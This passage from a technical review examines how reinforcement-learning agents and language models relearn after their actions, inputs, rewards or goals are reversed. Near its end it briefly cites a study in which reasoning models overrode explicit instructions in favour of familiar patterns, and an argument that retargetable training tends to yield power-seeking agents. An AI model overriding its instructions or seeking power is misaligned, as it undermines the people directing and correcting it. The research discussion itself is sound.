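Here r is the reward for the move, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all states s″ that the agent can reach from s′. The agent picks the best next state, and a separate inverse model I(s, s′) supplies the action that leads there. If someone permutes the actions, the values remain correct and the agent only has to relearn the inverse model.

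The researchers tested this in an 11-by-11 grid, where an agent could move in four directions and lost one point per step until it reached a goal. After training, they shuffled the four action labels. On average over 50 runs, the agent with state-to-state values learned the new labels much faster than an agent using ordinary Q-learning.

But ordinary Q-learning also recovered quickly. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to its old values being closer to the correct ones than the values in a blank table would be. This is likely in the grid, because one step in the wrong direction adds only about two moves, so even a value attached to the wrong action is off by about two points. Separating goals from actions might help more where wrong actions do more damage.

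The method also needs a deterministic environment, because taking the maximum over next states assumes that the agent can always choose the best possible outcome. When the researchers made every move in the grid random, the learned values looked much the same as when every move succeeded, so they were far too optimistic.

A simpler approach is to keep the entire policy and insert a small trainable layer between it and the motors. If the policy commands a, the motors receive Ta, where T is a matrix that starts as the identity, so it changes nothing at first. For six motors, T has only 36 entries, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical policy network. Reversing one motor requires changing one entry from 1 to −1. Gradient descent must take that entry through 0, where the motor does not respond to the policy at all, so control weakens before it can improve.

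Feigelis, Sheffer and Yamins (2017), in *Modular Continual Learning in a Unified Visual Environment*, also kept old networks intact. Their agent learned tasks on a simulated touchscreen, such as touching the right half for a dog and the left half for a butterfly. When a cue announced a new task, the agent froze its existing modules, added a new one, and trained a small controller to set how much each module contributed at each layer. In one test, where the cue came but the task stayed the same, performance returned almost immediately to its earlier level, and the controller relied mainly on the old module.

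That test shows that the controller can detect when nothing has changed, which is useful but easier than handling a reversal. The controller's weights are never negative and add up to 1, so it can select or blend the old modules' outputs but cannot reverse their sign. If dogs now belonged on the left, the new module would have to provide the reversal.

### Choosing from a list of reversals

A system that knows the possible changes in advance can pick one from a list instead of passing gradually through zero. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) does this for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motor commands. The experiment uses four reversal patterns, each of which flips the sign of three commands: the first three, the last three, the even-numbered ones or the odd-numbered ones. The active pattern changes without warning every 250 steps while the robot is running.

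The method keeps one policy, trained to run under a fixed reference pattern. Write G for the diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s that describes the current pattern, R for the one that describes the reference pattern, and q for the policy's command. The method sends the robot GRq. The robot's wiring applies G again, and because reversing a sign twice restores it, the motors receive

G(GRq) = Rq

which is exactly what they would have received under the reference pattern. If the method always knew the current pattern, the robot would therefore run exactly as if nothing had ever changed.

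In practice, the method has to infer the pattern. After each step, five small networks use the robot's state before and after the movement to estimate what signal its motors received. The method then works out what signal the command would have produced under each of the four patterns, and raises the probability of the patterns whose signal matches the estimate. If the command was +0.8 and the motor appears to have received −0.8, patterns that reverse that motor become more likely. The probabilities carry over from step to step, with an assumed 0.2% chance that the pattern changes at any one step.

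The method inferred the correct pattern on 98.55% of steps and typically needed three steps to find the new pattern after a change. Its average return (total reward per run) was 3,297, compared with 2,046 for a method that learns to adapt from recent experience. SAC, a standard algorithm, got 2,287 with the same 8.4 million steps of practice but no way of identifying the pattern.

The comparison was not fully fair, because the five estimating networks were trained separately, with the correct patterns as labels. A second experiment, on a simulated reaching arm called Reacher, addressed this by giving a SAC agent the same estimates of the pattern as an extra input. Explicitly reversing the commands still worked better in all five pairs of runs, and also when the changes swapped motor channels as well as reversing signs. As with the students who knew how the bicycle's steering worked but still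 fell off, giving a learned policy information about which reversal is active is evidently not enough to make it use that information well.

The method failed a stricter combined test of success that Zhang and colleagues had registered before the HalfCheetah study, partly because it beat SAC in only seven of ten pairs of runs. It also needs a list of possible changes beforehand. The experiment used four of the 64 possible sign patterns for six motors. If a fault were of a kind not on the list, the method would choose the least bad of several wrong answers.

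### Acting to find out what actions do

An agent with a complete list of possible patterns still needs evidence about which one applies, and when its outputs have changed, it has to produce that evidence by acting. Zhang and colleagues show that if two patterns differ only in motors that receive no command, no observer can tell them apart. Similarly, a driver who holds the steering wheel straight can't discover that someone has reversed the steering.

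Scrambled inputs are easier in this respect, because their values keep arriving whatever the agent does. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, compared the two problems directly. Like Tang and Ha, they gave each input its own module with shared weights, and trained the agent to balance a pole on a cart. The agent scored 482 even when they shuffled its four inputs every five steps, compared with 485 when the order stayed fixed for the whole episode. An ordinary recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, scored 23 under the same shuffling.

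They then gave each of the two outputs, pushing left and pushing right, its own module, again with shared weights. Both output modules receive the same signal from the rest of the network, so they can produce different outputs only if their memories differ. The agent has to build those memories by pushing the cart and observing what happens.

This agent balanced the pole well when the inputs and outputs were in a random order that stayed fixed during the episode. Its performance worsened as the researchers reshuffled both more often. Frequently shuffling the inputs alone had not hurt the earlier agent, so the decline probably comes from shuffling the outputs, which makes the agent's next push effectively random.

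Two opposite pushes are the easiest case, because trying one reveals the other. With k actions that have distinct and visible effects, an agent may have to try k − 1 of them to identify them all. A classifier with k renamed classes may likewise need examples of k − 1 of them, but it sees labelled examples without having to act on its guesses. A robot has to try each action in the world, and a wrong one may end the episode before there is time for another. The reversed motors of HalfCheetah are a favourable case because a single movement uses several motors at once and can reveal the directions of several.

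### Reversals halfway through training

*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports experiments on how well agents adapt when the rules of a game change while they are still learning. The agents are trained with Disco103, a rule for updating an agent's policy that an automated search produced in place of a human designer. Disco103 is itself a neural network and carries a memory from one update to the next. Luo kept its weights fixed in these experiments.

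The main game is Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball on an 8-by-8 grid. Each run lasted 174,000 interactions (single moves), and the change came exactly halfway. In separate conditions, Luo reversed the effect of the actions, mirrored the columns of the image, and reversed the sign of the reward, which changes whether the agent should catch or miss the ball. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play.

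The experiments compare Disco103 with two established algorithms. DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. A2C learns from recent experience without storing it. The table gives the average score over the whole period after the change and the score at the end.

| Change | Learner | Average after change | End |
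|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reversed | Disco103 | 0.563 | 0.965 |
| Actions reversed | DQN, buffer of 100,000 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
| Actions reversed | DQN, buffer of 28,672 | 0.656 | 0.940 |
| Actions reversed | DQN, buffer cleared at the change | 0.881 | 0.934 |
| Image mirrored | Disco103 | 0.626 | 0.992 |
| Image mirrored | A2C | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Reward sign reversed | Disco103 | 0.709 | 1.000 |
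| Reward sign reversed | A2C | 0.897 | 0.998 |

The averages for actions reversed come from 18 runs per learner, and those for the other changes from 12.

Disco103 adapted to reversed actions far better than DQN with its original buffer, but worse than DQN with a smaller one. The original buffer had a capacity of 100,000, so at the change it still held all 87,000 earlier interactions, in which left still meant left. This old experience outnumbered new experience until 50,000 interactions after the change, and Disco103's average score was 0.516 higher than DQN's. When Luo reduced the buffer to 28,672, the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN's average score was 0.090 higher than Disco103's. Emptying the buffer at the moment of the change increased DQN's lead to 0.315.

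The timing supports this explanation. A buffer that holds 28,672 records discards the last one from before the change after 28,672 interactions, and DQN with that buffer took about 31,000 interactions to reach a score of 0.8. With an emptied buffer, DQN took about 10,000. Disco103 took about 46,000. Stale data therefore accounted for most of DQN's apparent inability to adapt. It can't fully explain Disco103's slowness, because DQN recovered faster with the same buffer capacity.

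The comparison with matched buffers is fairer, because emptying the buffer requires knowing when the change happens, and Disco103 did not get that help. Disco103 also finished slightly higher than either version of DQN. But DQN reached only about 0.93 in runs without the change, so it had recovered almost completely.

Disco103's own memory contributed little to adaptation. When Luo froze it 500 updates before the actions changed, the average score afterwards was 0.553, compared with 0.563 without freezing. The agent's policy continued to learn, which was apparently enough for the agent to adapt.

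In a game with left-right symmetry, reversing the actions and mirroring the image are almost the same to the agent, although one changes outputs and the other changes inputs. In both cases, pressing left makes the paddle on the screen move right, and the correct response to any given image is the opposite of what it was. Disco103's similar average scores, 0.563 and 0.626, fit this. An agent that sees only the screen cannot tell which change was made, and correcting either its inputs or its outputs would work.

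A2C did much worse with the mirrored image. Starting from no experience, it reached a score of 0.990 in the first half of the run, but with the same amount of practice in the second half it reached only 0.326. Its earlier training had left it worse off than a beginner, which is negative forward transfer. One possible reason is that A2C learns only from actions it tries, and once its policy gives one action a probability near 1, it seldom tries the opposite. Stale records were not the reason, since A2C doesn't keep any.

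A2C's much better result after the reward reversal is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because even a randomly moving paddle misses seven balls out of eight. Luo describes all three changes as scored on the same scale. If that scale kept its original end points, random play would score about 0.86 after the reward reversal, and Disco103's average of 0.709 would mean that it kept catching balls it should have missed for a long time.

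In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, Disco103 scored 9.8 points before the actions were reversed and 8.8 at the end, while A2C and another standard algorithm, PPO, both ended between 5.2 and 5.4. But Disco103 reached 12.3 in runs without a reversal, so its final score was more than a quarter lower with one. The final scores of A2C and PPO were less than a tenth lower, though these algorithms also scored less than Disco103 without a reversal.

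These results come from a single-author preprint, and the games are very small. Luo also tried Disco103 on the full Atari version of Pong, but none of the 30 runs learned to play, so Luo could not test a reversal there. The finding about replay buffers is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because an agent that trains on stored experience keeps practising the old controls until the old records are gone.

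## Changed rewards: relearning by reinforcement

After a classifier's labels are reversed, each new example includes the correct label, but an agent whose rewards are reversed receives only the reward for the action it took. If the agent has learned to press the left of two buttons almost every time, and only the right one is now rewarded, it may receive zero reward thousands of times before it happens to press the right one. A person who knew that one of the two buttons always gives a reward would switch after the first zero. Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward, do not infer from a zero that the other button is rewarded.

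### The time needed to reverse a confident policy

Let z, p and t mean the same as in the calculation for swapped labels, with the old action in place of the old label. The old action used to earn 1 and the other action 0. After the reversal the old action earns 0 and the other earns 1, so the expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope with respect to z is −p(1 − p). For small steps, this gives

dz/dt = −p(1 − p)

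Because 1 / (p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), the time needed to go from an initial value c down to even odds is

T = ∫₀ᶜ (2 + e^z + e^(−z)) dz = 2c + e^c − e^(−c)

This is about 63 for c = 4 and about 3,000 for c = 8. For a classifier that learns swapped labels with cross-entropy loss, the corresponding values are about 5 and 9. At a learning rate of 0.1 and c = 8, the agent needs about 30,000 steps and the classifier needs about 90.

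The difference comes from the factor 1 − p, which is the probability that the agent tries the newly right action. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each attempt changes z by the learning rate times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The old action earns no reward, so z doesn't change. The new action earns a reward of 1 and lowers z by ηp, the same step that cross-entropy takes on one relabelled example. The agent therefore needs about as many successes as the classifier needs examples, or about 90 when c = 8, but at first it tries the new action only once in about 3,000 attempts.

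Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward does not speed up relearning on average. Each reward of zero then lowers z, but by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is tiny while p is close to 1. Giving each action its own logit halves both times, because one logit rises while the other falls.

The same factor appears in larger problems. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a general formula in which the slope for an action's logit is proportional to the product of how often the policy visits the state, the action's probability there, and the action's advantage (how much more it earns than the policy's average). An agent therefore learns slowly about states it seldom reaches as well as actions it seldom takes.

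With three or more actions, the best action's probability can even fall at first. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, consider actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the agent almost always takes the second. Occasionally trying the third pulls its average reward below 0.9, which gives the second action a positive advantage. Because the second action's probability is close to 1, its logit then rises at nearly full speed. The best action gains on it only if the agent tries the best action at least four times as often as the worst. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy stayed near a wrong action for about eight million iterations. Delays can also build up across states.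 *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action's logit in one state keeps falling until learning in the state two places earlier has passed a threshold.

Several modifications weaken the dependence on 1 − p. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) proposes a one-line change to policy gradient. *OpenSpiel* (2019) explains that, with this change, the policy's probabilities no longer weight the updates. In the two-action problem, z would then fall at a constant rate, and the times would be 4 and 8. This assumes the agent knows the reward for both actions. If it has to learn the rewards by trying the actions, it must divide each reward by the probability of the action taken, so trying a rarely chosen action produces a very large update. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*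 (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division gives the method higher variance than ordinary policy gradient.

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, use noise instead. When a policy nearly always picks the same action, the ordinary update and its random fluctuations both shrink to almost nothing. Their update has the same average but keeps the fluctuations, so a stuck policy drifts at random until it starts trying other actions. They also note that rewarding unpredictable behaviour encourages exploration but can change which policy is optimal.

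Mei and Osband modify policy gradient by multiplying each action's contribution to the update by a number between 0 and 1, which is small when a rare action turns out badly. For a limiting version of this method, they prove that the time to leave a wrong action grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds, as long as the best action has a reasonable share of the remaining probability. They also give a counterexample in which the method gets stuck because different states share weights, as they do in any neural network. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still recovered from bad starting policies faster with their method than with ordinary policy gradient.

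### When a familiar tool stops working

Outside such simple problems, a single failure is usually ambiguous, so an agent should not drop a good habit the first time it earns no reward. How long it should persist depends on how often the habit stops working, which researchers can't easily determine for a model pretrained on ordinary text. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle world in which they could set this frequency, described in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*.

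The player stands in a room whose exit is blocked by obstacles such as a locked chest. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing". If a fraction ν of chests have changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key:

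P(changed | k failures) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν = 0.05, the probability P rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has only one attempt left, the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − P) and the hammer with probability P, so the hammer is better once P exceeds about 44%. An ideal player therefore switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

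The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player. This player switched tools with a probability equal to the Bayesian probability, so after two failures it used the hammer 57% of the time, although using it every time would have won more games. The models learned to split their choices in a similar way, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

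The researchers then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. An attempt received a reward of 1 if the player left the room within a step limit, and 0 otherwise.

After reinforcement learning, the models chose the better tool more often, whether that was the key or the hammer. After one failure, when the key was still the better choice, the hammer's share fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when the hammer was better, its share rose from 56% to 77%. For obstacles that change 30% of the time, one failure is enough to justify switching, and the hammer's share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed between 74% and 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible player. Because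 the key wins most games, the training might have been expected to strengthen the habit of using it. A likely reason it didn't do so after two failures is that games in which the key works at once never reach that decision, so they provide no direct reason to keep using the key there.

The outcome was different when the original models seldom tried the hammer. The researchers replaced most of the training games with games by a player who switched only after four failures, too late to win within the step limit. Depending on the mixture, the hammer appeared after two failures in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions. At 1 in 232 or below, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning cut the small probability that these models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The hammer was still the better choice after two failures, but the models almost never saw it succeed.

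Near the boundary, models usually learned to switch tools on every obstacle or on none. The researchers tested nine obstacles, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 runs at seven levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch on no obstacles, 53 on all nine, and 19 on only some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers suggest that success on any obstacle strengthens a shared ability to switch after the usual tool fails. They have not examined the networks' internals to confirm this.

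### Counting successful groups

Which runs succeed looks like luck, but a calculation made before reinforcement learning predicts the odds. Let q_i be the probability that one attempt at problem i switches after two or three failures and wins, according to the original model. If groups contain N attempts and each problem comes up r times, the expected number of groups with at least one such win is

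D = Σ_i r × (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

Across 400 runs, a run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch on most of the obstacles. About one run in ten succeeded with 10 expected successful groups, and about nine in ten with 80.

The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts because an attempt's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt wins, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. One win with the hammer points the update in the right direction, and a second adds little. The standard budget of 102,400 attempts makes 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. Only 5% of the chests have changed, so at most about 20 of the larger groups can include a win with the hammer, fewer than the 35 needed for even odds of learning to switch. One run in ten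 learned to switch with groups of 256, and nine in ten did with groups of 4. When the same 400 problems were presented eight times each, still in groups of 256, all ten runs succeeded.

The count also predicted the effect of more training. At the 1-in-232 level, where no run had succeeded, the researchers gave ten runs four times the original budget and another ten eight times. Fifteen of the 20 succeeded, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. Restarting from the original model discards progress. When the researchers divided one long run into eight short ones, at least one short run succeeded in only three of ten trials, compared with nine of ten undivided runs.

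The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the number of groups needed, while model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 and 85 million parameters. These models are all tiny, with a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and the study tested only GRPO and its variants. The researchers also tried the puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained language model. It was less likely to switch after one failure when its prior for the usual tool was stronger. However, it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so the researchers could not test whether the count applied to it.

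### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly changed the starting probability of the rewarded answer in larger models. They fine-tuned some copies to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates more often ("boosted") and others to avoid it ("suppressed"). They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only the complete, exact quotation. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

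| Model | Suppressed | Unmodified | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 42.8 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |

The suppressed copies are the closest to a reversal of reward, because training first discouraged the quotation and then rewarded it. None of them recovered, including the copy of Qwen2-7B, although the unmodified model learned the quotation almost perfectly.

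Partial credit can help when complete successes are rare. When Clay and colleagues rewarded answers for being close to the quotation, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%. The improvement was larger on a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved it 3.9% of the time. This rose to 10.2% when training rewarded only the correct answer, and to 92.2% when it also gave credit for five intermediate steps.

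Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently detailed rewards can teach behaviours with almost no initial probability. Their results support this for rare behaviours, but the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, still never produced it after training with partial credit. The suppressed copy in the mathematics experiment also stayed at 0%, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, the highest available without the correct answer. The copy may therefore have relearned nearly the whole solution without producing the final number. These experiments used one quotation and one mathematics problem, so the percentages may be quite different for other tasks.

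### Earlier control over rewards

Earlier training could also affect a reversal by changing how much a model learns from each later update. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested this with pairs of identical copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Each copy played a game in which it gave two answers, each either A or B. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered, a design taken from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs. Both copies then learned a new game with different answer tokens.

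The copies that had controlled their rewards learned the new game faster than their twins. Their expected reward, averaged over the four sequences that the game could reward, rose by 4.0 percentage points more. Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of having control, not from harm done by lacking it.

Part of the benefit came from practising consistent answers. Copies that only imitated the controlling copies' answers gained 3.35 points over copies without reward training, compared with 3.81 for the controlling copies. In a second experiment, Schulz gave both copies in a pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy still learned a later task faster, by 8.7 points.

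The evidence on reversals is weaker. When the new game rewarded A and then B, the opposite of the original rule, the advantage in a replication with eight new starting models was only 0.61 points, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.82. All the copies had been practising that sequence in another game, so they already produced it often when the test began and had little left to learn. The test also calculated the expected reward exactly from the model's probabilities, so no copy had to find the right answer by chance. Control may therefore make a model quicker to train without making it better at discovering a reversal.

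### Retargeting an agent through its reward

Some training processes produce the same behaviour whatever the designer rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a process retargetable if changing the reward parameters changes what the trained agent does. Let θ be the reward parameters, such as the points given for each item in a game, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the trained agent ends up with an outcome in the set A. The process is retargetable from A to another set B if a single permutation φ of the parameters reverses every preference for A:

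if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

A process that always produces an outcome in A fails this test for every φ.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to show how retargetability depends on exploration. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose each item has a fixed point value, which the agent earns if it holds the item at the end. If an algorithm can explore these rooms but its agent learns to stay in the first one because the key is worth more, training with the two values swapped will produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. DQN explores too little to leave the first room under any such reward, so points for the sword cannot affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that finds distant places and remembers how to return to them, to be much more retargetable. They base this comparison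 on which places the algorithms are known to reach, and did not train agents with the rewards swapped. They introduced the definition of retargetability to argue that retargetable training tends to produce agents that seek power.

Their definition compares agents trained from the same starting network under different rewards. But after a reversal, training starts from a policy that already fits the old reward, so the result also depends on how confident that policy is and how long training continues. In the two-action problem, training for t = 1,000 is more than enough to reverse a policy that starts at c = 4. After the same training, a policy that starts at c = 8 still takes the old action about 99.95% of the time, though it would eventually reverse if training continued.

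### Does reinforcement make agents stubborn?

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite one earlier study in which reasoning models overrode explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns, but another in which reinforcement learning made language-model agents explore more in simple choice problems. Their own experiment used the same algorithm to produce both stubborn and responsive models, changing only how often the original model tried the better action. The results for the boosted and suppressed copies in the film quotation experiment fit the explanation that this frequency matters. Reinforcement learning therefore has no general tendency to make agents stubborn, but it strengthens an old habit when the agent seldom tries the better alternative.

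However, an agent can respond well to evidence during a game and still be slow to adapt when its rewards change. A model that switches to the hammer after two failures is applying a rule that its rewards have strengthened. If the designers later rewarded it for continuing to try the key, it would have to unlearn that rule. The two-action calculation implies that this takes longer the more decisive the model has become. None of these studies tested such a second reversal in a language model. The closest evidence is A2C's poor recovery in the mirrored version of Catch.

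Designers can estimate the risk before training by measuring how often the model already produces the new behaviour. If it almost never does, brief supervised training on that behaviour may help more than a longer run of reinforcement learning. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never learned the film quotation from rewards, but after fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 42.8%, the same rewards increased the rate to 100%.

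## Changing the goal without retraining

Someone who has only played poker to win can try to lose as soon as a friend suggests it, without thousands of hands of practice at losing. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, measured how well people do this. They taught 19 people a simple poker-like game in which each player holds two cards and bets on the hand, then told them to try to lose, without giving them feedback on their bets. On average the participants earned 64% of what a perfect player would have earned, both when trying to win and when trying to lose, though individuals varied a lot. If the payoffs for winning and losing were swapped, a player who kept using a perfect winning strategy would have scored −100%, because that strategy bets the most on the hands most likely to win.

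To do the same, a network would need a representation of the task that can change without affecting skills such as reading the cards and judging a hand. A network trained only to win has no obvious place for such a representation, because the same weights encode both its skills and its goal. Lampinen and McClelland designed a network that separates the two.

### Turning one task into another

Their network first produces a task vector z, a list of 512 numbers that describes the task. It can derive z from a short phrase or from examples. In the card games, each example is a hand, a bet and the reward the bet earned. The network encodes each example as a list of numbers, takes the largest value in each position across all the examples, and processes the result further to get z.

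A second network, H, reads z and sets the weights of a third network, T, by adjusting a set of default values. A network that sets another's weights is called a hypernetwork. The whole system then computes

y = D(T_H(z)(E(x)))

where T_H(z) means T with the weights that H produces from z. E and D are an encoder and a decoder, as in the formula at the start of this report, and all the tasks in a domain share them. T takes the place of the core C. Changing z therefore changes what the system does with a hand of cards, but leaves all of its trained weights alone.

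Lampinen and McClelland treat switching from winning to losing as another task, whose input and output are themselves task vectors. They call it a meta-mapping. The system derives a vector m for it from a phrase such as "switch to losing", or from pairs of task vectors, such as those for winning and losing at blackjack. It then applies the same networks to the task vector for poker:

z_lose = T_H(m)(z_poker)

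The system can play poker to lose if z_lose replaces z in the first formula. During training, it alternates between performing ordinary tasks and transforming task vectors. For the transformations, the loss is the squared distance between the vector it produces and the correct task's vector.

Lampinen and McClelland prove that the simpler method of adding a fixed vector to z, such as a "lose" vector, can't handle every change of task. For example, if a swap turns task A into task B and B back into A, a fixed vector v would have to satisfy both A + v = B and B + v = A, which is possible only if v is zero and A and B are the same.

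The card experiment used eight variants of each of five games, and the system was trained on 36 of the 40. The four held-out variants were those in which the aim is to lose at poker. When the system first applied the "lose" transformation to poker, it earned 85% of what a perfect player would have. This is higher than the human average, but the system already played the winning version almost perfectly and had practised losing at the four other games. The human participants had practised one game briefly, though they also had a lifetime of other experience.

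### A reversal that instructions alone did not produce

The reinforcement learning experiment was a stricter test because the new task reversed a rule that had always held in training. An agent moved around a small room containing objects of two colours, one good and one bad. In some tasks it had to pick up the good objects, and in others push them off the edge. Training used five pairs of colours. In four of them, each colour was good in some tasks and bad in others. In the fifth, red was always good and blue always bad. Lampinen and McClelland then tested the agent with blue as the good colour.

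The table gives the agent's reward as a percentage of the best possible reward. In the last row, the agent received only a description of the new task, such as "pick-up, red, blue, second", where "second" means the second colour is good.

| Method | Picking up | Pushing off |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-mapping, tasks given by examples | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| Meta-mapping, tasks given by language | 69.2 | 74.9 |
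| Description of the new task alone | −92.8 | −79.7 |

With the description alone, the agent kept collecting red objects almost perfectly. It had learned what "second" meant for the other four pairs but did not apply it to red and blue. To test whether training on meta-mappings had helped only by improving the task vectors, Lampinen and McClelland also gave the description alone to an agent with that training. This agent did not do significantly better, which suggests that the transformation itself produced the improvement.

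The averages for the successful results are imprecise. The 95% interval for pushing off from examples runs from 42.0% to 94.6%, and the researchers chose when to stop training partly by checking performance on the other held-out task. Meta-mapping's advantage over language also depends on the domain. Language alone performed at chance when the card-playing system had to lose at poker, but it matched meta-mapping at classifying images, where each new concept closely resembled one from training. The language network was small and had learned only a few set phrases, so the comparison is weak evidence about how large language models respond to written instructions, which a later section covers.

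### The cost is paid in advance

The system can adapt at once because it has already practised many transformations. In the image experiment, it learned concepts such as "red and triangle", then had to recognise new ones after an instruction to replace one colour or shape with another. For replacements it had practised on other concepts, its accuracy was close to perfect once training included about 12 different replacements. For replacements it had never practised, accuracy rose with the number in training, but even with 32 in training it was perfect in only 40% of runs.

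Lampinen and McClelland also trained the system to compute polynomials in four variables and to transform them by squaring them, adding or multiplying by a constant, or permuting the variables. They trained it on 20 transformations, using 60 pairs of polynomials for each. On a scale where 100% means no error and 0% means no better than always answering zero, it scored 89.0% on new polynomials with the trained transformations and 85.5% with 16 others that it inferred from examples. With the task vector left unchanged, it scored 4.3% and 19.3%, respectively.

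Some of those unpractised transformations permuted the variables, a small version of the input scrambling discussed earlier. Ordinary networks need gradient descent to adapt to such a change, but this system adapted without changing any weights. However, four variables have only 24 possible orders, and the system had practised other permutations. Lampinen and McClelland list the need for structured training on the relationships between tasks as an important limitation. Their results are no evidence that a network trained only to win could switch to losing.

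If the first attempt is imperfect, further learning can start from it. In the polynomial experiment, the researchers froze all the weights and adjusted only the task vectors for the new tasks, so performance on the old tasks could not suffer. The total error accumulated during learning was 24.58 when it started from the transformed vector, compared with 192.89 when it started from the average of all the trained task vectors, the next best option.

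### Rewriting the target of a search

Most networks have no designated task vector, but training might produce something similar. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes using such a structure for AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Researchers would find the search process inside a model, find the model's own representation of the intended aim, and make that aim the search's target. This can succeed only if the model contains a general search process, the process takes its target from a separate representation, and researchers can find and rewrite that target.

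A general search process takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. One simple example is A*, an algorithm for finding routes. It keeps extending whichever partial route has the lowest value of

f(s) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the length of the route so far, which ends at s, and h(s, g) is an estimate of the distance remaining from there to the goal g. In a maze, the straight-line distance can serve as the estimate. Changing g is enough to make the same algorithm find a route somewhere else.

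Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubt that trained models contain anything like this. One calls the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, made with little evidence. The same commenter argues that search is inefficient, since a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. The model might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good candidates, and a new target might change only which candidate the model picks.

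Wentworth replies that this describes brute-force search, whereas A* uses its estimates to avoid most of the bad routes. He says a general search process also helps break a problem into parts, because a model can apply the process again to each part. He adds that people evidently have such a process, citing a colleague whose jobs included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The example shows that a general search process is possible, but not that gradient descent tends to produce one.

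A more damaging objection is that training may build shortcuts that work for only one goal. A model that always has the same goal doesn't need an estimate h(s, g) that works for every g, so it can learn a simpler function h(s), the distance to its usual goal. If researchers then rewrite the target but leave h(s) in place, the search will still explore the region around the old goal first. It would eventually reach the new goal in a small maze, but it might run out of time in a large problem.

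Another commenter illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those methods would not help, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. The commenter expects specialised shortcuts to multiply a system's speed, so a system given a new goal could be far less capable than one trained for that goal from the start.

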